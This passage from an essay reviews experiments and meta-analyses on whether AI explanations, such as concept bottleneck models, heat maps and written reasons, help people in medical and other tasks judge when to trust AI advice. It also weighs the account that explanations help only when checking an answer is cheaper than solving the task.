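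A CBM resembles two of these types. Its list of detected concepts is like feature attribution, except that the features have names and the answer actually depends on them. Its editable concepts let users create their own counterfactuals. For example, they can click on "striped chest" to see what the model would have answered without the stripes. The average result for counterfactuals gives no reason to expect much benefit from this, though users who make the change themselves may learn more than those who only read about it.

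### Teams against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is another meta-analysis, covering 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

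The result depended strongly on who was better alone. Teams beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

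This pattern suggests that people would do worse than the model in the email and sparrow experiments, because the model was more accurate than unaided people in both. But the groups that saw concepts did slightly better than the model. In the email experiment, so did people who saw only the label, so the concepts can't be the only reason. The 2024 melanoma study fits the pattern better, since the clinicians scored well below the model whether or not they saw features.

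In October 2026 the same researchers published an update covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and excluding eight outliers reduced it to 0.20.

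In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over unaided people (p = .002). This is weaker evidence for explanations than Haag's comparison, because it compares different studies rather than people who received the same AI with and without an explanation. The studies with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2024 collection and suggest that explanations have done poorly partly because participants seldom find out whether they were right. When people had explanations but no feedback, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.31. When people had both explanations and feedback, teams did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the 74 papers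 included any feedback, and no study compared people with and without it, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference.

The idea is still relevant to CBMs, because the email and sparrow experiments gave no feedback. A user who learned the true species after each photograph could discover, for example, that "striped chest" means little in the sparrow model, which detects it on almost every bird. A dermatologist who receives biopsy results could learn this way, but someone sorting email often could not.

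### Explanations of skin diagnoses

An average can conceal that explanations have opposite effects when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A large study of skin diagnosis, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, measured the two effects separately. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's answer and how confident it was. The others also saw a heat map, similar photographs, or a language model's written reasons for the answer.

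These texts resemble a list of concepts in prose, because they named visible features such as an irregular border. They changed lay people's accuracy more than the plain answer did, in both directions:

| Change from unaided accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

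The overall difference between the kinds of support was not significant, but accuracy suffered significantly more from AI errors when people had the written explanation (p = .035). The text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with other models, the text would improve overall accuracy whenever

4.8 × q > 6.5 × (1 − q)

which is true for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy without helping anyone tell good advice from bad.

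The lay participants do not seem to have checked the texts closely. Dermatologists rated the quality of every explanation, and when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people gained about 12 points more from a text than from a heat map (p = .002). Across all groups, AI support raised accuracy by about 11 points on harmless moles but only about one point on melanomas.

In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely disease in each photograph, without a list to choose from. Zewe reports in an MIT news release, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and the written explanation by 17.7, but chance could easily have produced that difference (p = .268). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does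 it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published article and says the difference was not significant.

The release adds that clinicians were not misled by the AI's mistakes. This is limited reassurance, because physicians without AI named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, and wrong advice could hardly lower that score. With AI support, they got about a third of the cases right, while the AI got about four fifths right, so their main problem was rejecting or overlooking correct advice. Xu and colleagues found that medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same cases (p = .037), which is better evidence that expertise offers some protection.

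Explanations can help doctors in other tasks. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in npj Digital Medicine, gave physicians diagnoses from a language model. Physicians were 7.2% more accurate when the model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave the same kind of output without an explanation (p = .040). They were 9.7% less accurate with a list of alternative diagnoses than with step-by-step reasoning (p = .004), so the format of an explanation can affect accuracy even if Haag's broad categories do not.

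### Correct explanations of wrong answers

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found that medical training did not prevent overreliance on written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest x-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 x-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time, using four kinds of support in random order: the AI's finding alone, a heat map, a written explanation, and both a heat map and a written explanation.

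Text explanations alone led people to accept too many wrong findings. Adding a heat map reduced this problem, and the combination was the most useful explanation. Clinicians in the skin study by Furby and colleagues also did slightly better with heat maps and concepts than with concepts alone, but the difference was not significant. A heat map may make named features easier to check by showing where to look.

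Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. Explanations helped when they were accurate and the advice was right, or when they were inaccurate and the advice was wrong. A correct description of the x-ray misled people when it came with a wrong finding, and a description full of errors made them less likely to accept a right one.

A CBM can meet this condition in some tasks but not others. In the sparrow task, every wrong answer came with at least one wrong concept. In the email task, all six concepts could be right when the answer was wrong, so a user who checked them would have good reason to accept a wrong answer.

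### When checking is cheaper than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a general account of why most explanations do so little to improve decisions. It argues that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, whether or not it describes how the AI reached that answer.

In one example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze, and the user has to decide whether this is true. With only the answer, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. A path that does so doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, but it gives the user a reason to look for one.

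The saving is easy to express. Let S be the effort of solving an item, V the effort of checking the AI's answer, and q the AI's accuracy. Someone who checks every answer and solves only the items where the check fails spends V + (1 − q) × S on average. This is less than S only if

V < q × S

If an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer saves effort only when checking takes less than 80% of the effort of solving the problem. Otherwise a careful person might as well ignore the AI, and a less careful one will accept its answer unchecked.

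Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, which included mazes and trivia questions, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, teams in which the person saw just the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The sorting required judgment, and the researchers did it after the results were known.

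Experiments that set the effort and reward of checking in advance are a better test. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats the decision to check the AI's advice as a trade-off between the two. When the task was made harder, explanations reduced overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone. Overreliance rose when explanations were harder to understand and fell when the bonus for accuracy was larger. People therefore seem to accept wrong advice partly because checking it is not worth the effort.

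### What this predicts for concepts

According to this account, a CBM helps people only if its concepts are easy to see, correct concepts guarantee or nearly guarantee a correct answer, and judging the concepts takes less effort than deciding without the model.

The last requirement is hard to meet. Someone who has checked all six sparrow concepts has already examined every feature needed to name the bird. If they know which species each feature points to, the model has saved them almost no work. In a maze, by contrast, someone shown the path doesn't have to search for it. Concepts should save more effort when they are easy to judge but hard to combine. In blackjack, for example, adding up the cards is easy, but few people remember the best move for every hand. A model might also save effort by picking out the few relevant features when there are hundreds of possible species.

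When concepts are hard to see, checking them can be as difficult as making the diagnosis. A lay person who cannot tell whether a mole's border is irregular cannot check an explanation that mentions it. The account predicts that such people will mostly ignore the concepts or trust the answer more because of them.

The sizes of the gains loosely fit these predictions, but their order could easily be due to chance. Fixed concepts beat label-only advice by three to six points in blackjack, three for sparrows and two for emails, while the features in the 2024 melanoma study added less than one point. The uncertainty in each figure is larger than most of the differences between the figures.

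### Evidence against the account

A closer test is to see which decisions improved. If people use an explanation to check answers, they should accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. If it merely persuades them, they should accept more of both. The table shows how accuracy changed when people saw an explanation as well as the AI's answer, in percentage points:

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
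|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for a skin diagnosis, lay people | +5 | −7 |
| Melanoma features, clinicians in 2024 | about +2 | about −5 |
| Sparrows, fixed concepts | +5 | about −5 |
| Sparrows, editable concepts | +4 | about +5 |
| Emails, fixed concepts | about −1 | +13 |
| Written reasoning on law school logic questions | +27 | +20 |

In the two skin studies, the concepts seem to have persuaded people, as the account predicts for features that are hard to judge. Contrary to the account, fixed concepts seem to have persuaded people in the sparrow task, where the features were easy to check, and helped them resist wrong advice in the email task, where the features were harder to check. The sparrow and email results rest on very few items with wrong advice, so they count against the account but don't refute it.

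The logic questions in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues pose a different problem for the account. Students who saw written reasoning scored well above the AI and improved on both kinds of advice. Successful checking would produce this result, yet Fok and Weld class written reasoning about logic problems as an explanation that does not allow checking. Perhaps students can check an argument by following it step by step, and the physicians studied by Spitzer and colleagues in 2026 could do the same with a diagnosis. But the account no longer predicts anything if every explanation is classed as checkable once it has been shown to work.

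Before an experiment, researchers could have one group judge the concepts and another solve the task unaided. They could then use the differences in time and accuracy to predict whether the concepts would help people with each task. No published study of concept bottleneck models appears to have done this.
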